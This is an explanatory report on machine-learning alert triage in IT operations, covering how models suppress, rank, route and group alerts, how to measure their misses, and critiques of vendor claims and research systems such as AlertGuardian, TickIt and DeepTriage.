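# Machine-learning alert triage in IT operations: how it goes wrong unnoticed, and how operators detect model drift

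## How alerts become incidents, and where a model decides

Companies that run websites, payment systems or cloud platforms watch them with monitoring software, which sends an automatic notice, called an alert, when part of a system leaves its expected state. An incident is an unplanned interruption or degradation of a service, and it may set off a single alert or several hundred. Operations teams must decide which alerts matter, how urgent they are, who should deal with them and which belong together. This work is called triage. There is often more of it than people can do by hand, so many teams leave part of it to a triage model, a program trained on past alerts or incidents to suppress, rank, route or group new ones. When such a model makes a mistake, the monitoring system usually reports no error, and people don't complain about alerts they never saw.

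### From a measurement to an engineer's phone

Every alert begins with a measurement, which may be a metric (a number recorded at regular intervals, such as response time), a log (the text a program writes as it runs) or a probe (a test request that checks whether a service answers). An alert rule applies a yes-or-no test to that measurement. The example rule in *Alerting rules*, part of the manual for the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, tests whether a service's mean response time over five minutes exceeds half a second. When it does, the alert becomes "pending", and it "fires" only if the breach lasts ten minutes. The engineer who wrote the rule also gave it the severity label "page", which means the alert should reach somebody's phone at once.

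Prometheus then sends the firing alert to a separate notification program, described in the manual page *Alertmanager*. This program removes duplicates, merges similar alerts into one message and picks the recipient from a routing tree in a configuration file. For example, if a network fault cuts half the copies of a service off from their database, hundreds of alerts can fire, but the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond, gets one page. The program can also mute alerts. A "silence" blocks matching alerts for a set time, and "inhibition" blocks alerts about a cluster's parts while an alert about the whole cluster is firing.

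This chain uses no machine learning. A person wrote every threshold, label and route, and a colleague can read the configuration to find out why an alert went where it did. Fixed rules can still fail unnoticed. Grafana, which makes monitoring dashboards, warns in its documentation that careless inhibition rules "can silently suppress alerts". But a faulty rule keeps failing in the same way until somebody edits it.

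### Four decisions

A model can act at four points on this path. One is suppression, which means hiding, muting or delaying an alert so that nobody is notified when it fires. The model uses the new alert and the record of how similar alerts behaved to choose between notifying someone now, waiting, and notifying no one. Nobody sees the result unless an engineer checks a list of suppressed alerts.

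A model assigns each alert a severity level based on its text, the affected service and the size of the deviation. Microsoft's Azure Monitor has five levels, from Sev0 (critical) to Sev4 (verbose). The on-call engineer sees the level, and other software also acts on it. The grouping feature in Datadog's *Intelligent Correlation* includes only alerts from monitors that page someone or carry a high-priority tag, so an alert with too low a priority is also left out of the grouping.

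A routing model assigns each incident to a team based on the incident's description and the history of who fixed past incidents. A team that receives another team's incident will usually notice and pass it on, which leaves a record of reassignments. Until the incident reaches the team that can fix it, that team doesn't see it.

Grouping compares a new alert with the incidents already open and either adds it to one of them or opens a new one. If the alert is added to an open incident, the people working on that incident may see it, but nobody gets a new page. An alert can also go through both suppression and grouping. In PagerDuty, a widely used paging service, an alert that outlasts its pause under the *Auto-Pause Incident Notifications* feature goes on to the grouping step, where it can still be added to an open incident without paging anyone.

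Triage systems make these decisions with different techniques. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote. A trained classifier learns from past alerts with recorded right answers, called labels, and predicts the answer for a new alert. It suits suppression, severity and routing, which each have a short list of possible answers. Clustering needs no labels and suits grouping, because it puts together alerts with similar wording, timing or location. ServiceNow's *Automated alert grouping* uses a related method, matching new alerts to patterns that recur in old ones.

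A large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text, can take in the alert, the logs and recent software changes together and produce a decision with a written explanation, though the explanation may read well and still be wrong. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates LLMs as superhuman at observing logs but weak at telling a cause from a coincidence, according to the summary of his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026).

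### What "suppress" means in three kinds of product

PagerDuty's auto-pause is the mildest form of machine-learning triage. It uses past behaviour to estimate whether an alert is "transient", meaning that similar alerts usually clear by themselves. If so, it holds the notification for 2, 3, 5, 10 or 15 minutes, a period the customer chooses. The alert stays visible in a table with the status "Suspended", and a responder can turn it into an incident at any time. If the alert clears during the pause, PagerDuty creates no incident. Otherwise, it opens one and notifies people when the time runs out.

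For a lasting failure, the harm is therefore a delay of at most 15 minutes. Brief failures are harder to handle because the model counts an alert as harmless if it resolved without a human, even if someone should have investigated it. For example, if a hypothetical database dropped out for ninety seconds every night, the model would class each outage as transient until the database failed to recover.

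Dynatrace, another monitoring vendor, has gone further and muted problems that keep coming back. It credits its "AI causation engine" with this, but the procedure in Dynatrace's *Detection of frequent issues* is a set of fixed limits that anyone can check by hand. When a new event arrives, the software collects the earlier events of the same type, on the same machine or service, that were both longer and more severe. It withholds the alert if any one of these conditions holds:

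- the past 24 hours contain at least three such events;
- those events lasted at least 12 hours in total;
- the past seven days contain at least seven such events;
- those events lasted at least 50.4 hours in total, which is 30% of a week.

In Dynatrace's own worked example, a 28-second processor overload follows five others within a day. Four of those were longer and more severe, which exceeds the limit of three, so the software sends no alert, even though the four lasted only 170 seconds in total. The software repeats the test every minute, and a milder event stays muted until it has outlasted enough of the earlier ones. A serious failure can therefore go unreported because earlier failures that day were slightly worse.

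In a thread titled *Frequent issues* on Dynatrace's user forum, a customer said that a production problem on a host raised no alert because the software had classed the problem as frequent. This single report is unverified, but it matches what the procedure would produce. Dynatrace now describes muting alerts "without notice" as a limitation of the feature. It announced in *Transition from frequent issue detection* (2026) that it is phasing the feature out on its latest platform and will instead correct the sources of false alarms.

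Merging hides an alert inside an incident that people are already looking at. In PagerDuty's *Intelligent Alert Grouping*, a new alert joins an open incident if the algorithm classifies it as similar, the incident is less than 24 hours old, and the last alert to join did so within a set time window. Each added alert restarts the window, so one incident can keep collecting similar-looking alerts for most of a day. PagerDuty warns that a longer window causes more "overgrouping", where an unrelated alert joins the incident, and recommends a five-minute window for critical services.

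If overgrouping puts an unrelated alert in an incident, the software resolves that alert with the others when a responder resolves the incident. The algorithm learns from corrections only when people merge incidents or move alerts by hand in the web application, so it learns nothing from a wrong merge that nobody notices. PagerDuty concedes that the reasons behind a grouping are "difficult to trace".

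LLM agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, also merge alerts. Microsoft sells one, Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping services running). Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Alerts* explains that the agent checks for new alerts every minute and acknowledges them. If the same alert rule fires again within three hours, the default window, the agent merges the new alert "silently", increasing a counter without starting a new investigation. Because the agent matches alerts by rule, a second alert with a different cause still joins the first investigation.

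AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes an agent that compares each new incident with the investigations active in roughly the past 20 minutes, then either links it to one of them or starts a new one. The agent posts the link and its reasoning to the customer's ticket system and chat channel, and a person who disagrees can undo the link in the agent's web application. A wrong merge therefore produces a message that somebody may read, whereas in Microsoft's system it only increases a number in a column.

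### Advice and action

An advising model makes a suggestion and a person decides, while an acting model carries out its own decision, and people find out afterwards or not at all. Microsoft's agent can do either: in Review mode it proposes a repair and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it makes the repair and reports it. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, which affect real customers, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before giving it more freedom. In March 2026 Microsoft listed Review as the default for incident response plans, but by June it listed Autonomous, so a team that accepted the June default was not using the mode Microsoft recommends for production.

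A triage model that hides alerts is acting, not just advising, even if it never changes a server. Yet review mode asks for approval only for infrastructure changes, such as restarting a server. The agent can acknowledge or merge an alert without approval, although these steps determine whether a human hears about the problem. Microsoft presents this as a benefit in a before-and-after comparison, in which the agent acknowledges the alert immediately and nobody is woken up.

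Some vendors use a confidence score to decide when their software acts on its own. ManageEngine's Site24x7 monitoring platform does so only when the score for its diagnosis is at least 90%, a company director told CiOL, an Indian technology outlet. That safeguard works only if diagnoses scored at 90% are right nine times out of ten.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

To judge a suppression model, sort its past decisions by what should have happened. An actionable alert is one that, with hindsight, someone should have acted on. Take an invented month with 10,000 alerts, of which 100 were actionable, and a model that notifies people of 200:

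| | Actionable | Not actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Model notifies a person | 60 (true positives) | 140 (false positives) |
| Model suppresses the alert | 40 (false negatives) | 9,760 (true negatives) |

The false positives are needless pages, and the false negatives are missed alerts. Precision is the share of the model's positive decisions that are right, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. But F1 weights the two equally, and few operators would consider a needless page as bad as a missed outage.

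Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98.2% here. A model that suppressed every alert would score higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless alerts, but its recall would be zero. Whenever actionable alerts are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how the model handles the harmless ones.

Rarity also lowers precision. If only 10 of the 10,000 alerts were actionable and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would find 6 of them among about 147 notifications, and precision would fall from 30% to about 4%. Precision figures from two companies, or from two months, are therefore hard to compare without the base rate, the share of alerts that are actionable.

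Precision also depends on which decision counts as "positive". If a vendor treats noise as the thing to find, the same invented figures give a precision of 99.6%, because 9,760 of the 9,800 suppressed alerts were noise, even though the model suppressed 40 of the 100 alerts that mattered. The operator can fill in only half the table, because people saw the 200 notifications and can judge them, but nobody opened the 9,800 suppressed alerts that include the 40 missed ones.

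### Deployment in late 2026

Learned alert grouping and pausing are now standard paid features of the large monitoring products, and LLM agents have moved from preview to general sale. AWS released its DevOps Agent to all customers in spring 2026 (InfoQ, *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, 2026) and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. AWS cites a university that resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of two hours, but this is one case and the two hours is an estimate. Microsoft claims that it runs more than 1,300 agents on its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. In December the start-up NeuBird launched an agent that acts as incident commander, the role that directs the response (Stevens, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, 2026). Stevens's article comes from a paid media partner of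 the conference where the launch took place.

Vendors most often cite noise reduction, a measure on which a model that suppressed every alert would score 100%. New Relic claims 27% less alert noise among customers who use its AI features, a figure repeated in Express Computer's *New Relic report links AIOps adoption to faster releases*. ManageEngine told CiOL of reductions of 50% to 60% or more in trials with 40 to 50 customers. In these accounts, neither company gives the number of actionable alerts suppressed along with the noise.

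Surveys funded by monitoring vendors suggest that IT teams use AI widely but check it poorly. Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that 62% frequently rely on AI agents to find out why a system broke, and more than half have no way to measure whether the agents are right. Most said that agents help them spot problems sooner, but 14% said that recovery had become slower. ITmedia's *実運用へ広がるAI活用、「SRE」にも変化* describes a Dynatrace survey of 919 people at large companies, in which managers said that AI had shortened repair times less than they had hoped. Neither survey, as reported, gives the share of teams that let a model hide alerts.

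Some experienced teams deliberately limit AI's role in incident response. The video game publisher Krafton lets AI tools help its responders search for causes and draft reports, but leaves the decisions to people. Junghun Kim, an engineer there, said at a conference in June that AI "can still make wrong judgments during incidents" (quoted in TechTarget's *Datadog shops*).

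## Deciding which alerts to suppress and how severe the rest are

Suppressing an alert spares someone an interruption but carries a small risk of missing a real fault. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the alert is to need action and how much harm a missed fault or a needless interruption would do.

### When hiding an alert is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that an alert is actionable, C_noise the cost of interrupting someone for nothing, and C_miss the cost of hiding an alert that needed action. Notifying a person is a mistake only if the alert is noise, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_noise. Hiding the alert is a mistake only if it was actionable, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Hiding is therefore cheaper when p × C_miss is less than (1 − p) × C_noise. Solving for p gives the suppression rule:

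Hide the alert if p < C_noise / (C_noise + C_miss)

If missing an actionable alert is as bad as 500 needless interruptions, an alert should be suppressed only when its chance of being actionable is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. An alert that is 99% likely to be noise should still reach a person, because its 1% chance of being actionable is about five times that threshold.

The threshold varies from alert to alert. It rises to 4.8% on a test server, where a miss might be only as bad as 20 interruptions, and falls to 0.01% on a payment service, where a miss might be as bad as 10,000. A short pause of the kind PagerDuty sells lowers C_miss, since a lasting failure still reaches someone within 15 minutes, so a team can pause alerts that it couldn't safely drop.

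The harm done by an interruption also changes during the day, because someone who has already had nine useless alerts is more likely to dismiss the tenth. *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay* (2020) describes a system that ranked unusual movements in business metrics, dropped those that closely tracked a higher-ranked one, and sent each user at most ten alerts a day. This limit protects people's attention, but it ignores how serious a missed fault would be. On a day with twelve unrelated faults, two go unreported, however certain the model is about them.

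The suppression rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 0.2% of the alerts given a score of 0.2% are actionable. Many detectors don't produce calibrated scores. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), a paper on security alerts, warns that scores from Isolation Forest, an algorithm that measures how unusual a data point is, are not calibrated probabilities. A team can use these scores to sort alerts, but can't compare them with a threshold based on costs.

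Suppose a model gives each of 50,000 alerts a 0.1% chance of being actionable, and the team hides them all. The team considers one missed actionable alert as bad as 500 needless interruptions. If the score is right, the team missed 50 actionable alerts, which is as bad as 25,000 needless interruptions. Notifying people of all 50,000 would have caused 49,950, so hiding them was the better choice. But if 0.5% were actionable, the team missed 250, which is as bad as 125,000 needless interruptions, and it should have hidden none of them. The model may rank alerts equally well in both cases, so a test of its ranking wouldn't reveal the problem.

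Scores that are too high are easier to notice than scores that are too low, because engineers quickly complain about excess alerts but not about alerts they never see. Scores can end up too high when a team balances its training data, which it may do by removing most of the noise because actionable alerts are so rare. If half the training examples are actionable but only 0.5% of real alerts are, a score of 20% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.13%. A team that hid alerts with raw scores below 0.2% would therefore hide almost nothing.

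### Four times the misses at the same noise reduction

Missed alerts are also hard to detect from the usual summary figures. The table uses an invented service with 100,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are actionable, and a model that hides 80,000. It compares a month in which the model's recall is 95% with one in which it is 80%.

| | Recall 95% | Recall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable alerts that reach a person | 475 | 400 |
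| Missed alerts | 25 | 100 |
| Needless notifications | 19,525 | 19,600 |
| Noise hidden | 79,975 | 79,900 |
| Share of all alerts hidden | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80.45% | 80.30% |
| Total cost, in interruptions | 32,025 | 69,600 |

The number of missed alerts quadruples, but accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. A dashboard that tracks noise reduction shows no change, because the engineers get 20,000 notifications in both months. They find 75 fewer real problems among those notifications, but that could also happen in a month with fewer faults.

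If a miss is counted as equal to 500 interruptions, the total harm more than doubles. Notifying people of every alert would bring the total to 99,500, so even the worse month is less harmful than having no model, and a team that made only this comparison would leave the model unchanged.

An acceptable overall rate can also conceal a problem with one type of alert. In the worse month, 100 of the 80,000 suppressed alerts were actionable, or 0.125%, which is below the 0.2% threshold. But suppose 75 of those 100 belonged to one type that the model suppressed 1,000 times. Then 7.5% of the suppressed alerts of that type were actionable, almost 40 times the threshold. To find such a case, the team has to check samples of suppressed alerts and break the results down by type.

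### What Huawei Cloud's engineers found wrong with their alerts

Triage models learn from alerts that people have configured, often badly. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, examined more than 4 million alerts that Huawei Cloud's monitoring system produced over two years under 2,010 alert rules. They picked out the 30% of rules whose alerts took longest to process, along with every hour in which one region produced more than 200 alerts, and they read the incident reports from the same period. Experienced on-call engineers then decided which of the patterns were real problems, and 18 engineers answered a survey about them. The result was six "anti-patterns":

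- Unclear name or description, such as "Instance x is abnormal". All 18 engineers said that this affects diagnosis, and 11 rated the effect as high.
- Misleading severity, which 16 of the 18 considered a problem.
- Improper or outdated rules, such as an alert on a machine's processor load when the service copes well without that machine. Thirteen engineers rated the effect as high.
- Transient and toggling alerts, which clear by themselves within a short time or fire and clear over and over. Seventeen engineers saw an effect.
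- Repeating alerts from a single rule, also a problem for 17. During one five-hour flood of 2,751 alerts, a single rule at the lowest severity level produced about 30% of the alerts in each hour.
- Cascading alerts, where one failure sets off alerts in the services that depend on it. All 18 engineers saw an effect.

Most items on this list concern too many alerts rather than missed ones. This may be partly because searching by processing time and volume finds alerts that took up engineers' time, not alerts that nobody looked at.

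Huawei Cloud's engineers use blocking rules to hide transient, toggling and repeating alerts that they consider uninformative. In the survey, they generally rated these rules as effective. But Yang and colleagues found no clear criteria for measuring the effect, so engineers could only judge it "by their feeling". Deciding when to end a rule was also an unsolved problem. Rules need to change when the service changes, but outdated ones are hard to detect. A rule that hides real faults could therefore still get a good rating, because the engineers who rate it notice only that they receive fewer alerts.

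### How a real fault ends up hidden

A suppression model can easily misclassify a real fault as a passing spike, as with the hypothetical database that drops out for ninety seconds every night. Some serious failures also start with only a few alerts. Yang and colleagues give the example of a memory leak, in which a program uses more and more memory. If nobody acts on the early alerts, many services may later fail together.

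An alert that is usually noise can also signal a real fault. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a noise filter at a large internet company that treats constant and regularly recurring alerts as noise. During training, the filter adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and learns which real alerts tend to occur with it. It then scores each new alert by its similarity to the artificial one and hides those that score 0.7 or higher. One of the company's machines restarts every night and sets off a burst of alerts, which the filter should remove. But if the machine restarted one night because its disk was failing, the alerts could look the same as on any other night.

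The filter also replaces identifiers, such as the name of an individual copy of a program, with a common placeholder. On data from a gaming service, this raised the share of hidden alerts from 90.2% to 95.1%. But the filter then can't distinguish an alert that has recurred harmlessly on one copy from the same alert on another. In their tuning advice, Yu and colleagues write that a higher threshold hides more alerts, but by their own rule it hides fewer, so an operator who lowered the threshold to miss fewer alerts would miss more.

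Engineers at the same company were sceptical of suppression based on time patterns. Another part of AlertGuardian proposes changes to alert rules, which engineers can accept or reject. Across four services, they accepted 158 of 194 proposals (81%) to remove duplicate rules, but only 30 of 285 proposals (11%) to add time-based conditions, such as silencing a daily spike. Yu and colleagues explain that such conditions are prone to error when the workload varies. The noise filter, however, hides regularly recurring alerts without engineers' approval.

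A rare type of alert has little or no history for a model to learn from. Bo Yang (2025) notes that severe cloud network failures occur only a few times a year worldwide but cause most of the financial losses. A trained classifier still scores a rare alert, based on what it has in common with familiar ones. If most past alerts from the same service were noise, the new one may also get a low score.

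AlertGuardian's filter should do better with rare alerts, because they have little in common with alerts that fire every minute. But Yu and colleagues had only nine days of data for each service, six for training and three for testing, which is too little to show how the filter handles failures that happen a few times a year.

Sometimes the model learns the mistake from a person. Suppose engineers mute an alert during a three-month migration and forget to unmute it afterwards. An expiry date would end the mute on time, but the records from those three months would still contain hundreds of alerts that nobody acted on. A model trained on these records would learn to treat the alert as harmless and keep suppressing it.

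Labels can similarly carry over mistakes from old rules. According to ServiceNow's *An overview of alerts for Event Management operators*, an alert's severity usually comes from the monitoring tool that raised it. If a team uses that severity as the right answer in training, the model learns to repeat any mistakes in the tool's rules, and if the team also uses it in testing, those mistakes count as correct. For example, if an old rule wrongly labels every full disk as "minor", a model that does the same will get a perfect score on those alerts.

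### Too low and too high

A model can set an alert's severity too low, in which case the response starts late or not at all. The alert may still be in a list, so the damage depends on how long it takes someone to find it. The model can also set the severity too high, so that the alert interrupts someone and may draw them away from a more serious problem. When this happens often, people stop trusting the severity level, and they respond more slowly to alerts that really are severe or miss them.

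Accuracy gives equal weight to severity ratings that are too low and ratings that are too high. Two hypothetical models each rate 1,000 alerts and get 15 wrong, so both are 98.5% accurate. The first rates ten critical alerts as minor and five minor ones as critical, while the second rates five critical alerts as minor and ten minor ones as critical. If a rating that is too low does as much harm as 100 interruptions, and one that is too high does as much as a single interruption, the first model's errors are equivalent to 1,005 interruptions and the second's to 510. A test of a severity model should therefore count the two errors separately and measure how many levels off each rating was, since rating a critical alert one level too low does less harm than giving it the lowest level.

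The right severity level can also change over time. Yang and colleagues point out that a level may go out of date when engineers make a service more tolerant of faults. A broken machine that once stopped the whole service may now do no harm, so its old level is too high. If a company removes a backup system to save money, the old levels for alerts about the remaining system can become too low.

*Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* compares two simple ways to choose which security alerts people should look at first. Sorting by severity can put doubtful detections at the top of the list, whereas sorting by the detector's confidence can miss critical attacks that are hard to detect. The cost rule avoids both problems because it uses both the probability that an alert is real and the damage if it is.

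### Earlier models that ranked alerts and incidents

Researchers were training models for this purpose well before LLMs became common in operations. In *Automatically and Adaptively Identifying Severe Alerts for Online Service Systems* (2020), Zhao, Jin and colleagues developed AlertRank because hand-written priority rules missed severe alerts and wasted engineers' time on alerts that weren't severe. AlertRank uses an alert's wording and timing, along with unusual behaviour in the underlying measurements. It ranks the alerts with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On data from a large commercial bank, its average F1 score was 0.89, higher than that of every method the researchers compared it with.

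AlertRank's F1 score doesn't show how many severe alerts it misses, because F1 weights precision and recall equally. A model with 99% precision and 81% recall has an F1 of 0.89, and so does one with 81% precision and 99% recall. Out of 500 severe alerts, the first would miss 95 and the second 5.

In *How Incidental are the Incidents?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ranked incidents instead of alerts. They studied 18 online services at Microsoft and found that many incidents were "incidental", meaning that engineers didn't prioritize the fix once they had identified the cause. They trained a neural network called DeepIP on past incidents to estimate how likely a new one was to be incidental.

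DeepIP reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.808, while the best competing method averaged 0.624. Here, AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen incidental incident higher than a randomly chosen important one. Guessing would give 0.5. At 0.808, DeepIP still put about one pair in five in the wrong order. That may be good enough to decide which incident to read first, as long as someone reads the rest. It isn't enough to justify hiding the bottom of the list, because AUC measures only the order of the scores, not whether they are calibrated.

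### What LLMs add, and what their tests leave out

Recent systems give some of these decisions to LLMs. In AlertGuardian, an LLM handles the alerts that remain after the noise filter. Every minute, it reads them together with the company's documents and past incident tickets and decides whether anyone needs to act. If it judges an alert to be a "transient anomaly", the system notifies no one. Otherwise, the LLM writes a summary with a probable cause and a proposed solution.

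On one gaming platform, the noise filter cut alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, with an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts. In a test on data from one service, the LLM correctly decided whether anyone needed to act 98.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues also report that the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. But this compares the periods before and after the system was introduced, so other changes could have contributed.

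An actionable alert has to get past both models before anyone sees it. If each model kept 95% of the actionable alerts and their mistakes were unrelated, about 90% would get through. Yu and colleagues don't report recall for the LLM's decision. They also take the correct answers from incident reports, so if a fault never led to a report, its alerts count as noise and the system scores better for hiding them.

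*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform. The system handles customers' support tickets rather than automatic alerts, but, as in alert triage, it has to pick out the few cases that need urgent attention. Whenever a ticket gets new messages, the LLM reads them and assigns the ticket to a category such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss. It then notifies the team responsible for that category, unless somebody has already escalated a similar ticket. It does not escalate tickets in the category "Others".

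Between August and December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Support staff rated 472 of these escalations, about 81% of them positively. The researchers used 160 of the rated tickets, all from November and December, as their test set. The best version of the system reached a precision of 0.818 and a recall of 0.912.

This recall figure covers only tickets that TickIt had already escalated. Tickets it missed were never rated, so the test can't count them. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of the 18,054 tickets it didn't escalate had needed escalation, it would have missed about 900 tickets and correctly escalated roughly 1,630, for a true recall of about 64%.

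The makeup of the test set also makes the results hard to interpret. If about 81% of the test tickets were correct escalations, as in the ratings overall, a program that escalated every ticket would have a precision of 0.81, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.90, which is higher than the 0.862 of TickIt's best version. So the test can be used to compare versions of TickIt, but it doesn't measure how well any of them finds urgent tickets among all the others.

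Liu and colleagues also tried the same task with different LLMs. With one set of instructions and no extra training, ByteDance's own model had a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.821. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had a higher precision of 0.916 but a recall of only 0.352. A team that switched to the smaller model and checked only the escalated tickets would see fewer false alarms and might conclude that the system had improved, even though it missed almost two-thirds of the urgent cases in the test set. The researchers suggest that the poor result may be because they hadn't adapted the instructions to the Qwen models. If so, changing the model while keeping the same instructions can cause misses.

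The wording of a ticket also affected the LLM's decision. An exaggerated description of a problem could trigger a needless escalation, and a bland description of a serious problem could lead the LLM to overlook it. More generally, an LLM that reads telemetry (the logs, metrics and alerts a system produces) may be misled by any text in it that outsiders can influence.

Operations teams now also let AI agents adjust alert rules. Help Net Security reports that this was one of the common jobs for agents in Splunk's 2026 survey, and suggests that teams accept the risk because they can undo a bad threshold in a minute. But someone has to notice the bad threshold first, and while one that is too sensitive produces extra alerts straight away, one that isn't sensitive enough may go unnoticed until there is an outage.

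### How often ignored or suppressed alerts lead to outages

Surveys suggest that many companies have had outages of this kind, though they can't show how many of them a model caused. In Splunk's *State of Observability 2025 Reveals Why Business Growth Runs on Telemetry Data*, 73% of respondents report outages caused by ignored or suppressed alerts. The research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,855 IT operations staff and engineers in nine countries in February and March 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts*. The British figure was 75%.

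Splunk sells monitoring software, and in ITPro's *IT teams are battling a surge in outages over missed critical alerts* it advises looking for tools that "accurately triage alerts". The company benefits from a high number, though that doesn't make the 73% wrong. The figure doesn't show how often such outages happen, since a company that had one counts the same as a company that has one every month.

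The survey question also combines ignored alerts with suppressed ones. A person ignores an alert after receiving it, whereas a person, a fixed rule or a trained model can suppress one. Computer Weekly's *Wie Observability und Security zusammenwirken können* reports that 13% of respondents admitted to hiding alerts often or always, far fewer than the 73% who had seen outages. The difference could come from occasional human mistakes, colleagues' decisions or automatic suppression. BetaNews' *Observability data drives key decisions on customer experience and more* (2025) reports that 76% of respondents to the same survey said they regularly used monitoring tools with AI features. This doesn't show that those tools hid the alerts, and a team that bought a triage model because of the 73% figure might be replacing one cause of missed alerts with another.

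NeuBird, the start-up that sells AI agents for incident response, asked a similar question and got a much lower figure. Its *2026 State of Production Reliability and AI Adoption* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 professionals, reports that 44% of organisations had incidents linked to suppressed or ignored alerts. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance industry publication, describes the same 44% as organisations that had such outages in the past year. The gap between 44% and 73% suggests that the result depends heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

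NeuBird also found that 78% of organisations had experienced at least one incident in which no alert fired, so customers noticed the failure first. Better triage wouldn't have helped in those cases, because a triage model can only process alerts that have fired.

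## Routing an incident to the team that can fix it

Choosing the team to handle an incident is hard in a large cloud company because the component that shows the symptom often isn't the one that broke. Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020), in *Scouts*, describe a Microsoft incident that began with a report of connection problems at a single internet address. The support team noticed that the load-balancing team had just installed an update in the same group of machines, so it sent the incident to that team. The load-balancing engineers found their machines healthy. The host networking team received the incident next and found nothing wrong either. It finally reached the physical network team, which quickly discovered that a switch had restarted and triggered a known bug.

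### What a wrong assignment costs

*An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) measured the share of incidents that 20 Microsoft services, including Office 365 and Skype, reassigned at least once. The share ranged from 4.11% to 91.58%. Five services reassigned more than 40% of their incidents, and half reassigned less than 10%.

The services reassigned serious incidents more often than minor ones, on average 41% at the second-highest severity level and 15% at the lowest. The exception was the highest level, where the rate was only 1.4%, probably because Microsoft calls in all teams for such incidents, so nobody has to pick one.

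In this study, Chen and colleagues report that reassignment increased triage time by a factor of 10.16 on average. The result is a source of the often-quoted claim that a wrong assignment makes an incident take ten times as long. Triage time runs from the first report until the right team has the incident, so it excludes the repair. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites the study for a tenfold increase in the time to mitigate an incident, which includes restoring the service.

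The figure may not measure delay at all. For each of the 20 services, the multiple that Chen and colleagues report is 100 divided by the percentage of incidents reassigned, give or take rounding. The service that reassigned 4.11% has a multiple of 24.32, and the one that reassigned 91.58% has a multiple of 1.09. A simple calculation would produce this pattern. Suppose triage time counts as zero whenever the first assignment is right. Let r be the share of incidents reassigned and T their average triage time. The average over all incidents is then r × T, and dividing the average for reassigned incidents by the average for all incidents gives:

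T / (r × T) = 1 / r

Because T cancels out, the multiple would be the same whether a wrong assignment wasted five minutes or five days. Chen and colleagues don't show their calculation, so this is a guess at what they did, but it fits all 20 services.

Gao and colleagues separately found that misrouted incidents also took ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those that went straight to the right team. They used nine months of records on incidents involving the team that runs the switches and routers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They warn that this sample is probably biased, because misrouted incidents may be harder to begin with. But they found that many of the transfers were avoidable, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

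Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect routing would have cut the time to mitigation by 32% for low-severity incidents, 47.4% for medium-severity ones and only 0.15% for high-severity ones. Medium-severity incidents therefore took about 1.9 times as long as they would have with perfect routing, which is a substantial delay but far less than ten times. Across all teams, better routing could have saved an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day.

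The researchers also read 200 rerouted incidents to find out what had gone wrong. In 122 of them, at least one team investigated only because the failing service depended on something that team ran. Upgrades caused 52 of the incidents, and the customer's own configuration or workload caused 28. The customer-caused incidents tended to involve more teams, because engineers couldn't see into the customer's systems and ruled out their own components one by one.

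### DeepTriage and its five suggestions

Microsoft has used DeepTriage on Azure since October 2017. An engineer who doesn't know where to send an incident clicks a button, and the system suggests five teams. It works as follows:

1. DeepTriage reads the incident's title, summary and first three discussion entries, along with details such as the data centre and the severity level.
2. Sixteen models score the possible teams. Ten are sets of decision trees trained on different parts of the data, and three more sets learned only from incidents that customers reported. The other three are an index of each team's most typical words, a search for similar past incidents, and a neural network.
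3. Each model returns its five best teams, with a confidence score for each.
4. DeepTriage gives each team the highest score it received from any model and shows the five teams with the highest scores.

The models learn from six months of resolved incidents. Each incident's label is the first team that mitigated it. The incident system records this automatically, so nobody has to label incidents by hand.

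Azure has more than 10,000 teams, and some of them received only one incident in six months. Pham and colleagues merged the rarely used teams into a single class called "Other", reasoning that poor results for them would hardly affect overall performance. But the overall score can be good even when a small team's incidents keep going to other teams. The word index and the similarity search partly address this problem because they can work with very few examples.

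The results vary by type of incident:

| Incidents | F1 score |
|---|---|
| High severity, core services | 91.15% |
| High severity (levels 0 to 2) | 86.88% |
| All | 82.95% |
| Reported by customers | 76.38% |
| Transferred at least twice | 74.14% |
| Reported by customers, high severity, core services | 71.49% |

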